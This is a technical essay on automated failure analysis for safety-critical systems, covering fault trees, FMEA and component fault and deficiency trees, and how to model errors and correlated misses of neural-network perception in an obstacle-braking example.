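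Two minor failures can be serious together. Suppose the braking system has a dashboard lamp that should light when automatic braking is unavailable. The fusion unit controls the lamp, and F disables both the lamp and automatic braking. W stands for a burnt-out lamp. A missing warning does little harm while automatic braking works. Losing automatic braking is also fairly minor if the lamp is lit, because drivers know they must brake themselves. If automatic braking and the warning both fail, a driver may wait for the vehicle to stop by itself.

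With "no automatic braking" and "no warning" as separate top events, the table includes these rows:

| Failure mode | Direct effect |
|---|---|
| B: brake does not brake | No automatic braking |
| W: lamp burnt out | No warning |
| F: fusion unit fails | No automatic braking; no warning |

A careful reader could spot the danger in the row for F. As with the two locked wheels in the brake-by-wire model, B and W appear together only if an engineer makes the joint effect a top event:

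$$
\begin{aligned}
&(B \lor F \lor P \lor (D \land U)) \land (W \lor F)\\
&\quad = F \lor (B \land W) \lor (P \land W) \lor (D \land U \land W)
\end{aligned}
$$

A program could create these joint top events automatically. But 30 system failures form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a person would have to judge how severe each combination is. The program cannot judge this from the annotations because they don't record that drivers rely on the lamp.

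### Experiments with analysts

Engineers have to understand an analysis well enough to notice its mistakes. At Rolls-Royce, Clegg and colleagues linked pieces of a fault tree to diagrams of the engine's functions, but the tree and the diagrams divided the system differently. For example, tracing a failure to control the position of the engine's vanes, which regulate its airflow, led into a separate function that moves them. Users found the links confusing, so in a later project the researchers put the failure logic inside the designers' own blocks.

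They had also concluded that the failure model for the vanes would have to leave out the redundancy between the engine's two control channels, with that redundancy covered elsewhere. Leaving it out makes a diagram easier to match to the design, but an engineer then has to combine separate models to see which failures in the two channels are dangerous together.

Controlled experiments give limited evidence on whether better notations lead to better analyses. *Experimental comparison of two safety analysis methods and its replication* (Jung, Höfig and colleagues, 2013) compared component fault trees with classical ones. Seven doctoral researchers solved tasks with both methods, and 11 industry experts did the same in the replication. Participants rated component fault trees higher for consistency, clarity and maintainability, but the number of correct solutions did not differ significantly.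 With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Mouaffo, Jamboti and Taibi, in *Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Dynamic Fault Tree*, tested two notations that can represent the order of events. Dynamic fault trees add special gates, such as those for spare parts, to a classical fault tree. State/event fault trees build on component fault trees and show the states of each component. Eight students and six university researchers took part, in two groups of seven, one for each notation. Both groups completed three increasingly difficult modelling tasks on a system that helps elderly people live at home. The tasks included changing a fault tree when the system gained a new component or behaviour.

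The averages were as follows. Quality is the mark for the finished model, and the highest mark anyone received was 10:

| Task | Minutes, dynamic | Minutes, state/event | Quality, dynamic | Quality, state/event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 27.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The group using dynamic fault trees was faster and, in the second and third tasks, more confident that its models were complete, but its models received slightly lower marks in all three tasks. The only statistically significant difference in the table was the time for the second task. With groups of this size, quality would have had to differ by about three points to give a reliable result in the two harder tasks. The comparison was also uneven because dynamic fault trees resemble the classical ones the students had learned in lectures. Mouaffo and colleagues add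 that the students were less motivated than expected and did not fill in the questionnaires properly.

*Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Fault Tree*, by Mouaffo, Jamboti and Taibi, compares state/event fault trees with classical fault trees combined with Markov chains. About 20 students used both techniques, with half the class starting with each. On a scale from 0.2 to 1, they rated the completeness of their models at 0.73 with state/event trees and 0.70 with classical trees and Markov chains. For ease of use, they rated state/event trees at 0.71 and the other technique at 0.74. State/event trees took 22 minutes on average, compared with 16 for the other technique. None of these differences was significant, so the figures do not support the study's conclusion that state/event trees were easier and more effective.

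These experiments are a reason not to treat an analyst's confidence as evidence that a model is complete. They are weaker evidence about automatic generation, because they compared notations for failure logic rather than comparing generated tables with hand-made ones. A more relevant experiment would give two groups the same braking system and a diagram that omits the power supply. One group would write an FMEA by hand and the other would review a generated one. The experimenters could count how many people in each group noticed that both sensors need power.

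### Libraries, checks and comparison with manual work

Supporters of automatic generation can answer some of these objections well by pointing to libraries of failures, which can remind engineers of what they might forget. The library that Stewart and colleagues supply with the Safety Annex includes valves stuck open or closed, unpredictable software outputs and loss of power. An engineer who went through this list for the camera detector would have to ask where the detector gets its power, even if the diagram showed only signals. But a library can also spread omissions. If a company added the published pump annotation, which does not mention low inflow, to its library, every project that used the annotation would have the same gap.

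Programs can also check a model for missing links. Clegg and colleagues describe scripts that verify that every failure mode feeds into a gate or port and that every functional failure leads to a top-level hazard. In the obstacle-braking system, such a check would flag a power supply that someone had drawn but not connected, or unwanted braking that was in the annotations but not in the hazard list. It could not detect that a power supply was missing from the model.

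Fault injection is a useful cross-check if it uses different information from the generated analysis. Injecting faults into a nominal model based on the same signal diagram would not reveal P either. On a prototype, an engineer could pull the sensors' fuse and see both reports disappear. This test does not depend on the model, but engineers can try only a small share of the possible fault combinations on real hardware. Stewart and colleagues also recommend that system designers check the nominal model against the safety requirements before anyone adds faults, to catch designs that are unsafe even when everything works.

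The strongest defence of generated analyses is that analyses made by hand leave out more. According to Stewart and colleagues, safety analysts often have to gather design details from several sources, and they typically stop at the system level, leaving the software functions largely unexplored. Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig (2016), in *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems*, report that engineers of medical devices at Siemens maintained their tables by hand and reused parts of them by copying and pasting. After each design change, engineers have to review all the FMEA tables or fault trees, whereas with component fault trees, a change to one component affects only that component's part of the failure model.

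A generated analysis probably omits fewer combinations of the failures that both methods consider than a manual one does, since nobody can work through thousands of pairs by hand. It is less clear whether it omits fewer causes. An analyst who inspects the vehicle might think of mud as a cause or notice that both sensors share a fuse, while a program works only with what is in the model. A local change can also have effects elsewhere. For example, moving a sensor to another power supply leaves the sensor's own failure logic unchanged but may create a new cause of failure that it shares with other components.

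Direct comparisons are scarce. Clegg and colleagues are convinced that integrating failure logic with the design will bring significant improvements, but they acknowledge that they have no hard evidence, because it is difficult to find similar projects and compare them over many years.

Automated analysis will also have to handle components that come without failure logic. Zeller and colleagues expect future systems to connect during operation to parts from other companies, some of which will come with little or no failure information. They call for methods that fill these gaps automatically. Until such methods exist, the safest simple choice is EMV2's default, which assumes that every incoming error reaches every output.

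### Validation and aviation guidance

Lisagor regards a safety model as a hypothesis that nobody can ever fully validate. Engineers who want others to rely on one therefore have to justify three things:

- **The method.** It must suit the system. Failure logic, for instance, requires a system that engineers can describe as separate components interacting along well-defined paths.
- **The language.** Its restrictions must not distort the result. AltaRica as used in OCAS, for example, cannot represent a failure with several possible outcomes.
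- **The assumptions.** Engineers must defend the choices they made in this particular model.

A company can reuse much of its case for the method and the language, but it has to defend the assumptions for each system. For the signal-only braking model, the engineer would have to state that the two sensors share no source of failure, which anyone with the wiring diagram could show is false.

ARP4761A is a revised industry guideline on safety assessment for civil aircraft. Stewart and colleagues reviewed a draft of its appendix on model-based safety analysis, and the final version may differ. Under the draft, the analysis was meant to be equivalent to traditional methods such as fault trees. The model would cover the architecture and both normal and faulty behaviour, and would develop along with the design. Engineers would compare the results with the safety objectives, as they do in a traditional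 analysis.

These conditions are sensible, but a model can formally meet them and still leave out a shared power supply. Equivalence is also hard to demonstrate. The two wheel brake models described earlier had the same number of components and kinds of fault but produced very different cut sets.

The study by Wilkinson and colleagues is research for the FAA, not official policy. They suggest that engineers should also examine the requirements and the meaning of the data that components exchange. They warn that two subsystems may interpret the same data differently, which is often hard to detect. They also say that the usual verification standards for aircraft software and electronics do not help when every component meets its requirements but the requirements are incomplete. In the braking system, the camera detector might send "no obstacle" both when the road is clear and when it cannot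 see, so the engineers responsible for the camera and the fusion unit would have to agree on what the message means.

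## Whether annotations can describe a learned component

So far the camera detector in the obstacle-braking system has had one failure mode, D, which covers both a cracked lens and a neural network that misses a pedestrian. This kept the example small but skipped the disputed question of whether a failure annotation can describe a mistake that a component learned from its training data. The existing notations work well for describing the effects of such a mistake but much less well for describing its causes.

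### Errors that fit the existing classes

A pedestrian detector takes in images and produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and usually a confidence score. Most of its errors have an obvious place among the deviation classes:

| Error of the detector | Deviation at its output |
|---|---|
| Misses a person | Omission |
| Reports a person where there is nobody | Commission |
| Puts the box in the wrong place, or labels a person as a post | Wrong value |
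| Reports a person several images too late | Late |

The fusion unit's annotation needs no change, because a missing camera report has the same effect on the brake whether the lens cracked or the network failed to detect a person.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that the failure analysis of a learned component is no different from that of ordinary software, and that the standard's existing recommendations apply. ISO 26262 is the car industry's functional safety standard, and it requires analyses such as FMEA. A learned component can have unusual faults, for instance in its training set, learning algorithm or network layout. But such a fault can only raise the error rate, and every error is an incorrect output for some input, as are most failures of ordinary software. Salay and colleagues add that some supposedly new faults are familiar. For example,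 if a neuron in a running network randomly changes its connections, the fault lies in the software that runs the network.

Several later fault trees include errors of learned components in this way. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a driverless freight train with two detection channels, one based on a neural network and one on conventional image processing. As in the braking example, only one channel needs to report an obstacle. The fault tree uses ordinary gates to combine temporary hardware faults, permanent hardware failures and "residual" failures to detect certain types of obstacle.

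Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does the same for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. A network examines 12 images in a row, and a conventional program confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai treats the network and this program as one component. An omission therefore means that the component failed to confirm a sign that was there, and missing the sign in a few images is not a deviation. The fault tree has a basic event for insufficient performance of this component. Pai calls this a departure from conventional practice, because aviation fault trees normally leave out software errors.

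Pai also corrects an earlier fault tree for the same system, which treated a missing alert as equivalent to a loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing even when every part of the system is operating.

### Mistakes without a fault

A camera's detector can miss a pedestrian who has the low evening sun behind them, even when the lens is intact, the detector has power, and the processor correctly applies the trained weights. If D stands only for broken parts, every variable in `D OR Omission-power` is then false, so the expression is false and the annotation implies that the camera reports the pedestrian.

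An engineer can avoid this by declaring the miss an internal failure mode, as the original D and Pai's basic event both do. The FMEA then lists the right effects, but its cause column can only repeat that the network missed somebody. The miss also differs from a fault like a cracked lens, which stays until a mechanic replaces the part, because the network works again once the sun is behind a cloud. It makes the same mistake if the same image returns, so Pai uses the term "systematic" for the errors of a network that has stopped learning.

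The car industry treats such cases under a second standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In its terms, a functional insufficiency is a weakness of a function that can cause harm even though nothing has broken, and a triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun, that turns the weakness into a wrong output. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) distinguishes insufficient performance from an insufficient specification, and says that ISO 26262 does not yet adequately cover the insufficiencies of AI components. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adds that a wrong output becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it enough. In the braking example, this compensation happens in the fusion unit.

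Salay and colleagues' claim about failure modes still stands, since a missed pedestrian is an incorrect output. Their inference from it that there is "nothing different about the failure analysis" is weaker, because an FMEA also covers causes and ways to detect the failure. They acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that ISO 26262 assumes engineers fully specify a component's behaviour, whereas a learned component has a training set instead of a specification. They add that some categories, such as "pedestrian", may be impossible to specify completely.

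This is a problem for the assumptions behind failure annotations, because the camera and fusion teams can recognise a deviation only if they agree on what the detector should report. The people who label the training images decide, one image at a time, whether a cyclist, somebody in a wheelchair or a mannequin in a shop window counts as a pedestrian, and they make mistakes. A partial specification helps a little. Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, a program can reject anything taller. This removes some false reports but doesn't find pedestrians the detector missed.

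The list of deviation classes works better, except for confidence scores. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for calibrated scores, meaning that reports with a score of 0.9 should be right 90% of the time. If a detector gives 1,000 reports a score of 0.9 and only 700 are right, the scores are too high, but no single report shows this. An engineer would need a deviation class for a long series of messages, and the fusion team would have to decide how such a deviation affects the braking command.

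Reusing annotations becomes riskier too, because a network can perform worse without any change to it or its connections. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with very different patients. They also expect systems in open environments to need retraining whenever new kinds of object appear. Salay and colleagues warn that even a slightly different training set can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily. Someone should therefore recheck the annotation after each update, even if the architecture model is unchanged.

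Most architecture models also leave out the route by which low sun reaches the detector. An engineer can add the surroundings as a component with an output called "scene". This adds the missing connection, but there is still no deviation, because low sun is a normal state of the world.

### Component fault and deficiency trees

The main attempt to repair this extends component fault trees, the notation in which each component has a small fault tree of its own. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, calls a functional insufficiency combined with its triggering condition a deficiency, and calls the extended notation a component fault and deficiency tree (CFDT). Formally, the old and new versions are collections of sets:

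$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{CFT} &= (\mathit{IFM}, \mathit{OFM}, B, G, \mathit{SubCFT}, C)\\
\text{CFDT} &= (\mathit{IFM}, \mathit{OFM}, B, D, M, G, \mathit{SubCFDT}, C')
\end{aligned}
$$

The patent *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024) defines the new elements. Here B and D are sets, unrelated to the failure modes B and D in the braking example.

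| Element | Meaning | Possible content for the camera detector |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathit{IFM}$ | Input failure modes, which arrive from other components | No power |
| $\mathit{OFM}$ | Output failure modes, which other components can notice | No report of an obstacle |
| $B$ | Basic events, which are failures that start inside the component | Cracked lens |
| $D$ | Deficiencies | Misses people in front of a low sun |
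| $M$ | Measures against failures or deficiencies | Check that rejects unusable images |
| $G$ | Gates | AND, OR |
| $\mathit{SubCFDT}$ | Smaller CFDTs nested inside, with their own inputs and outputs | A tree for the network alone |
| $C'$ | Directed edges that join the other elements | From "no power" to an OR gate |

An edge can start at a deficiency but cannot end at one. A deficiency is therefore a leaf of the tree, like a basic event, and an analysis program can treat the two alike.

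In the patent's example, a component has an internal hardware failure H and a deficiency L of its learning algorithm. An OR gate joins them, and an AND gate joins the result to a measure called runtime robustness detection. For the AND gate to make sense, the measure's event has to stand for the case where the measure does not work. With R for that event,

$$(H \lor L) \land R = (H \land R) \lor (L \land R).$$

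Neither H nor L is now enough on its own. This is reasonable for L if the check is independent of the network, but it may be too optimistic for H. If the robustness check runs on the hardware that failed, the check fails too, and {H} should be a minimal cut set.

Measures taken during development raise another difficulty. The patent's use case is a network that misclassifies a stop sign, and the suggested remedies are more training images or a second source of data, such as another camera. A second camera can work while the network errs, so its failure belongs under an AND gate with the network's error. Extra training images make the deficiency smaller or rarer, but they provide no barrier once the network errs. An engineer who put both remedies under an AND gate would make the fault tree show two failures as necessary when the network's error alone is enough.

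The new sets make deficiencies easier to track, but they do not let engineers express any new logic. *PANORover*, an earlier paper by Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck on the same case study, states that an ordinary component fault tree can represent functional insufficiencies as well as failures. Because deficiencies and measures now have their own labels, a program can print a table of every deficiency, its effects and the measures against it, which the patent calls a deficiency and effect analysis. A reviewer can see at once which deficiencies have no measure, which is harder when they are mixed in with failures such as cracked lenses.

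### The PANORover case study

The PANORover is a self-driving toy vehicle that closely resembles the obstacle-braking system. A person steers it by remote control, but it overrides the driver and brakes or slows down when it detects an obstacle. One control unit reads the distance sensors and drives the motors. A second runs the camera's neural network, combines its output with the distance readings and plans the reaction. Zeller and colleagues describe three infrared sensors at each end. In the later account, Zeller describes ultrasonic sensors and a YOLO network (a common type of object detector) used to detect pedestrians.

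Zeller started with two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. The architecture was already in Capella, the modelling tool from the earlier wheel brake example. Zeller added a CFDT element to every component, working back from the actuators to the sensors, and then analysed the minimal cut sets to find which combinations of failures and deficiencies lead to each hazard.

Zeller concludes that the method is feasible. One model covered both broken parts and functional insufficiencies, and it stayed consistent with the design because it was part of the same Capella model. Different experts could write the elements for different components at different levels of detail, and the cut sets showed where measures were missing. These benefits are believable, and most come from component fault trees in general. The evidence is a demonstration on a toy vehicle by the method's own developer. Someone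 would have to compare engineers who use CFDTs with engineers who use another method to learn whether CFDTs help them find more insufficiencies.

Zeller acknowledges that identifying hazards is very challenging for a system in an open environment, because different situations bring different hazards, failures and deficiencies. The model can include several top events to reflect this, but that makes it more complex. Zeller also reports that no method existed for quantifying deficiencies, doubts that merging an insufficiency with its triggering condition is always appropriate, and suggests that separate elements are sometimes better.

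### Low sun in the braking example

The braking example shows what separate elements add. From here on, D covers only broken parts of the camera detector. I is a weakness of the network, which overlooks people in front of a bright background, and T is the triggering condition, a low sun behind the person. The new annotation is:

```
Camera detector: Omission-camera = D OR Omission-power OR (I AND T)
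```

Substituting it into the tree for missing braking gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
&B \lor F \lor \big((D \lor P \lor (I \land T)) \land (U \lor P)\big)\\
&\quad = B \lor F \lor P \lor (D \land U) \lor (I \land T \land U).
\end{aligned}
$$

There is one new minimal cut set, {I, T, U}. The rows of the FMEA table that involve the two sensors become:

| Source | Event | Direct effect | Further effect |
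|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | D: broken part stops the reports | None | No braking, together with U |
| Camera detector | I: network overlooks people in front of a bright background | None | No braking, together with T and U |
| Surroundings | T: low sun behind the person | None | No braking, together with I and U |
| Ultrasonic sensor | U: fails to report an obstacle | None | No braking, together with D, or with I and T |

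By its order, {I, T, U} looks less urgent than {D, U}, since three events have to coincide instead of two. That impression is wrong. I is not an event that may or may not happen during a drive. If the trained network has the weakness, it has it on every drive, so the set amounts to {T, U}. And T is just weather. On a sunny evening both I and T are true, and the minimal cut sets shrink to

$$\{B\},\ \{F\},\ \{P\},\ \{U\}.$$

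The ultrasonic sensor has become a single point of failure. A program that discarded every cut set above order two would have removed the only evidence of this.

The result is worse on a fast road, where the ultrasonic sensor cannot serve as a backup, because {I, T} is then a minimal cut set. The vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian even though every part works as built.

Modeling false reports requires a separate pair of events. Let J be a tendency to mistake pictures of people for people, and let S be the presence of a bus with a life-size picture of a person on its side. Because one report is enough to apply the brake, {J, S} causes unwanted braking without any failure, and the ultrasonic sensor cannot prevent it. The PANORover's two hazards, collision and unintended stop, involve the same trade-off.

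All of this assumes that somebody thought of low sun. A designer will also think of fog and dark clothing, and can write a separate pair for each, plus a last pair $I_*$ and $T_*$ for everything nobody has thought of:

$$\text{Omission-camera} = D \lor P \lor (I_1 \land T_1) \lor \dots \lor (I_n \land T_n) \lor (I_* \land T_*)$$

At low speed, every new cut set has the form $\{I_k, T_k, U\}$, including the last one. Even without a complete list, the designer therefore learns that whenever the network misses a person, for whatever reason, only the ultrasonic sensor remains to detect them. That justifies a self-test of the sensor before each drive, or a third sensor beside it. The designer can get the same answer more simply by assuming that the camera report is missing and checking which single failures then prevent braking. This resembles EMV2's cautious default.

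But a designer cannot collect training images of $T_*$, test the vehicle in it or instruct the driver to avoid it. No one can check that $T_*$ leaves the ultrasonic sensor unaffected either, although the cut set depends on that assumption.

Even known conditions are hard to represent as true-or-false variables. Glare depends on the height of the sun, how wet the road is and how dirty the lens is, and three mild conditions together may cause glare that none would cause alone. Clouds can also prevent glare, so a more accurate expression might be "low sun AND NOT overcast". The NOT makes the system non-coherent, so search methods that rely on coherence do not apply directly.

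In *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees*, Herd, Kreutz and Trapp (2025) consider traditional fault trees limited in handling complex, interrelated conditions, particularly for perception. They replace true and false with fuzzy logic, in which a condition can hold to a degree, and use the resulting trees to find the causal paths where an intervention would help most. Fuzzy logic suits glare better than a yes-or-no variable does, but it doesn't help with conditions that nobody has listed.

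### Accurate outputs that cause harm

A failure annotation starts from outputs that are wrong. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from outputs that can contribute to a hazard, whether or not they are wrong. They ask whether the component performs as its developers expected from validation, and whether its output is accurate. The answers give four modes, for which they offer these examples:

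| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane-keeping function precisely locates old lane markings that road workers have removed | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is |
| **Unexpected** | An unmanned aircraft banks left, the best manoeuvre it learned, while the oncoming aircraft follows the rules and banks right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

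The right-hand column contains ordinary deviations, and the approach's contribution is in the left-hand column. Smith and colleagues separate three limits that annotations tend to merge: how close an output must be to the ideal value to count as accurate, how much error the requirements allow, and how much error the system can tolerate before it becomes unsafe. Suppose the requirements allow the camera detector to misjudge a distance by 50 centimetres, but the vehicle hits the obstacle if the error exceeds 30. An error of 40 centimetres causes a collision but meets the requirements, so an engineer looking for departures from the requirements would record no deviation.

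This case can be treated as a fault in the requirements. If they state that the lane-keeping function must find the currently valid lane, the old markings are a wrong value and the usual classes apply. An engineer should record the case this way once somebody has noticed it. The four modes help with noticing it, because an analyst who asks only what happens if the detector is wrong may never ask what happens if it correctly detects markings that are no longer valid.

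Smith and colleagues intend their modes for use alongside FMEA and describe them as a guide to systematic thinking rather than a complete list. They also leave out how a component's contribution depends on the other components, the part that HiP-HOPS automates. Whether an accurate output is hazardous depends on the rest of the system. In the aircraft example, it depends on what the other pilot does. An annotation that refers only to the component's own ports therefore cannot determine whether an accurate output is hazardous, even though "accurate but hazardous" would be easy to add to HiP-HOPS as another deviation class.

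### Looking inside the network

The lack of a specification again prevents engineers from annotating the layers or neurons of a network as they annotate valves and pumps. They can describe how a valve deviates because they know what it should do, but nobody decided what a particular neuron should do, so a program has no deviations to combine. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, consider it practically impossible to trace the values of a network's parameters back to specific requirements.

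Salay and colleagues include fault injection among the techniques that carry over to neural networks, with faults such as broken links or randomly changed weights. An engineer could use it to test how the camera detector responds to corrupted memory. But the program compares the damaged network with the intact one, which serves as the nominal model. If the intact network already misses the pedestrian in front of the sun, the damaged one misses them too, and the program finds no difference.

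Gleirscher and colleagues use a mathematical description of the network's layers for a different purpose, to divide all the images it classifies as obstacles into regions. Within a region, one can gradually change any image into any other without the classification changing at any point. The engineers then randomly sample real pictures of obstacles on tracks from a large database until every region contains at least one. Pictures that fit into no region show obstacles that the network misses. If there are many, the engineers retrain the network with more pictures and start again.

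Engineers doing an FMEA can use this to discover insufficiencies instead of guessing them. A group of misplaced pictures that all show fallen trees, for example, would give them both an I and a T to write down. The search depends on the database, though, so it will not find a type of obstacle that nobody has photographed.

Annotations also lose their point when one network takes over too much of a system. Some developers have trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. The architecture model then has one large component in place of a detector, a fusion unit and a planner, so there are no connections between them along which to trace a deviation, and every cause inside the component leads to every effect. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs.

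### Current practice

FMEA remains in use for systems with learned components. The National Academies include it with redundancy and hazard analysis among the basic tools for safety-critical systems, but they want the engineering process around it to change. Designers would first list operating scenarios, including weather, parked vehicles and possible attacks, and then specify how much training data each learned component needs for each one. Every learned component would also have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data.

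In the braking example, a novelty detector would be an imperfect measure against $T_*$, the conditions that nobody has listed. Networks learn only the features they need for their task, so they can fail to distinguish a new kind of object from familiar ones. The National Academies point out that nobody can test before deployment whether the novelties used to evaluate such a detector resemble those it will encounter. They also find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their training discounts rare events.

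Railway engineers have less guidance than car makers. According to Thomas and Conrad, the railway software standard EN 50716 mentions artificial intelligence but does not explain when or how to use it. The car industry has had ISO/PAS 8800 since 2024, which covers insufficient outputs of AI components as well as systematic errors and random hardware failures. Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt such approaches in the coming years. They also want designers to consider each component's failure modes when choosing an architecture, for instance when pairing a network with a conventional program that checks it. The research project safe.trAIn, which ran from 2022 to 2024 with 16 partners, planned to use CFDTs to assess obstacle detection for a driverless regional train.

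Thomas and Conrad also describe a way to make the list of triggering conditions more manageable. Engineers divide the conditions in which a train may operate into very small domains, called micro operational design domains, and check that the training data represents each one and that the network performs well in it. An FMEA could use the domains where the network performs badly as its values of T. However, the number of domains grows quickly. Light, weather, background, distance, posture and clothing with five values each already give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ domains, and a new kind of object may belong to none of them.

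Other analysts start from the insufficiencies. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) identifies the hazards that each known limitation of neural networks could cause in automated driving and assigns a risk level. The list of limitations is much shorter than any list of scenes, so an engineer can realistically work through it for every learned component in a model. The paper also covers deliberate attacks, such as a sticker on a vehicle that misleads the network. If attackers know about weakness I, they can cause T at will, and only the ultrasonic sensor then has to fail to complete {I, T, U}.

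## Probabilities and shared errors of learned components

The cut set {I, T, U} shows which events have to coincide for the vehicle to fail to brake for a pedestrian in front of a low sun, but not how often that happens. To calculate the frequency, an engineer needs an error rate for the network. This error rate is a different quantity from the failure probability of a valve, although a fault tree program accepts either as input. Multiplying error rates as if they were failure probabilities can give a result a thousand times too low.

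### Why a detector has no fixed failure rate

Parts such as brake actuators wear out or break at random moments, so engineers can give them a failure rate per hour. Heat and vibration change the rate, but two actuators of the same type in similar vehicles have roughly the same one. A trained network doesn't wear out, and since its mistakes are systematic, its error rate depends on which images it receives. Pai defines the rate as the share of wrong answers in an endless series of inputs, drawn at random from those the system meets in operation:

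$$p_f = \sum_x \Pr(x)\, 1_f(x)$$

Here $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$, and $1_f(x)$ is 1 if the network $f$ gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. Driving in a different place changes $\Pr(x)$, and retraining the network changes $1_f(x)$.

Suppose the network misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in ordinary light and 1 in 100 in front of a low sun. If 5% of pedestrians appear in front of a low sun, the network misses about 6 in 10,000 overall. On an east–west commuter route where 20% do, it misses about 21 in 10,000, more than three times as many.

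An engineer also has to convert an error rate per pedestrian before comparing it with a failure rate per hour. A delivery van that meets 20 pedestrians an hour and fails to detect 1 in 1,000 makes a mistake every 50 hours on average, while the same van on a motorway might go for months without meeting a pedestrian. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), where MTBF stands for mean time between failures, uses such information about trips and traffic to link perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, since not every missed object leads to a collision.

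Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a learned component misclassifies a random input. They combine the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, with tests of whether small changes to an image alter its classification. They also use fault trees to divide a safety target for the whole vehicle among its components, including the learned ones.

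The operational profile is hard to know in advance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways operation can differ from training. Fog or a faulty camera can degrade the images. A detector trained in summer may have to detect people in winter coats, and a dog may cross the road when the network has no category for dogs.

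### Two channels that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000

On fast roads, where the ultrasonic sensor can't serve as a backup, designers might add a second camera with its own network. Suppose that each channel misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and that the vehicle fails to brake only if both miss the same one. The answer depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the channels always miss the same obstacles:

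$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1 - p)$$

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, use nearly the same formula, leaving out the factor $1 - p$ because it is close to 1. For $p = 0.001$ it gives:

| Relation between the misses | Probability that both channels miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000001 |
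| Correlation of 0.1 | 0.000101 |
| One condition defeats both channels and causes all their misses | 0.001 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the second channel misses about 10% of the obstacles that the first one misses, instead of 0.1%. It is still a useful backup, but the vehicle misses a hundred times as many obstacles as it would with independent channels.

Let A and B stand for a miss by each network. If the annotations contain only these two basic events, the minimal cut set is {A, B}, and the program multiplies their probabilities to get 0.000001. It returns this figure whatever the true correlation is. To correct it, the engineer has to model what the channels share, as with the splash of mud. Let C be dense fog in which both networks miss every obstacle, and suppose that 1 obstacle in 10,000 appears in such fog. Then

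$$(A \lor C) \land (B \lor C) = C \lor (A \land B).$$

If the networks' other misses are independent and have a probability of 0.0009 each, the total is $0.0001 + 0.0009^2 \approx 0.000101$, the same as for a correlation of 0.1.

Channels can share errors even if no condition always makes them fail. Suppose 1% of obstacles are hard to see, and each network independently misses a tenth of these and none of the others. Each network's error rate is again 0.001. Both networks miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the hard obstacles, which is 0.0001 of all obstacles. The correlation is again about 0.1, although neither network influences the other.

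*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies a general form of this argument, by Littlewood and Miller, to neural networks. The difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a program developed by a certain method fails on input $x$. For two programs developed separately by methods A and B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

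The covariance is positive if both methods tend to do badly on the same inputs. It is negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, and then multiplying their error rates overstates the risk that both are wrong. A camera and a radar could be such a pair, since low sun doesn't affect a radar.

An engineer can also include the hard obstacles in a fault tree, with one event of probability 0.01 for an obstacle being "hard to see" and, for each of the two networks, an event of probability 0.1 for missing such an obstacle. The three probabilities multiply to 0.0001. The logic is simple, but the engineer needs an error rate for each condition instead of one average.

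### Evidence from separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that redundancy doesn't necessarily help software as much as hardware, since software fails because of design faults rather than wear. N-version programming still uses redundancy by having several teams write the same program independently and a voter take the majority answer.

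In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that programmers at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification, and that each version was extremely reliable. But the number of inputs on which more than one version failed was substantially higher than independence would predict.

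*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers who share a training background or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. It also cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can still improve reliability even when they are not independent. This is also true in the two-channel example, where at a correlation of 0.1 both channels together miss about a tenth as many obstacles as one.

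### Measured overlap between trained networks

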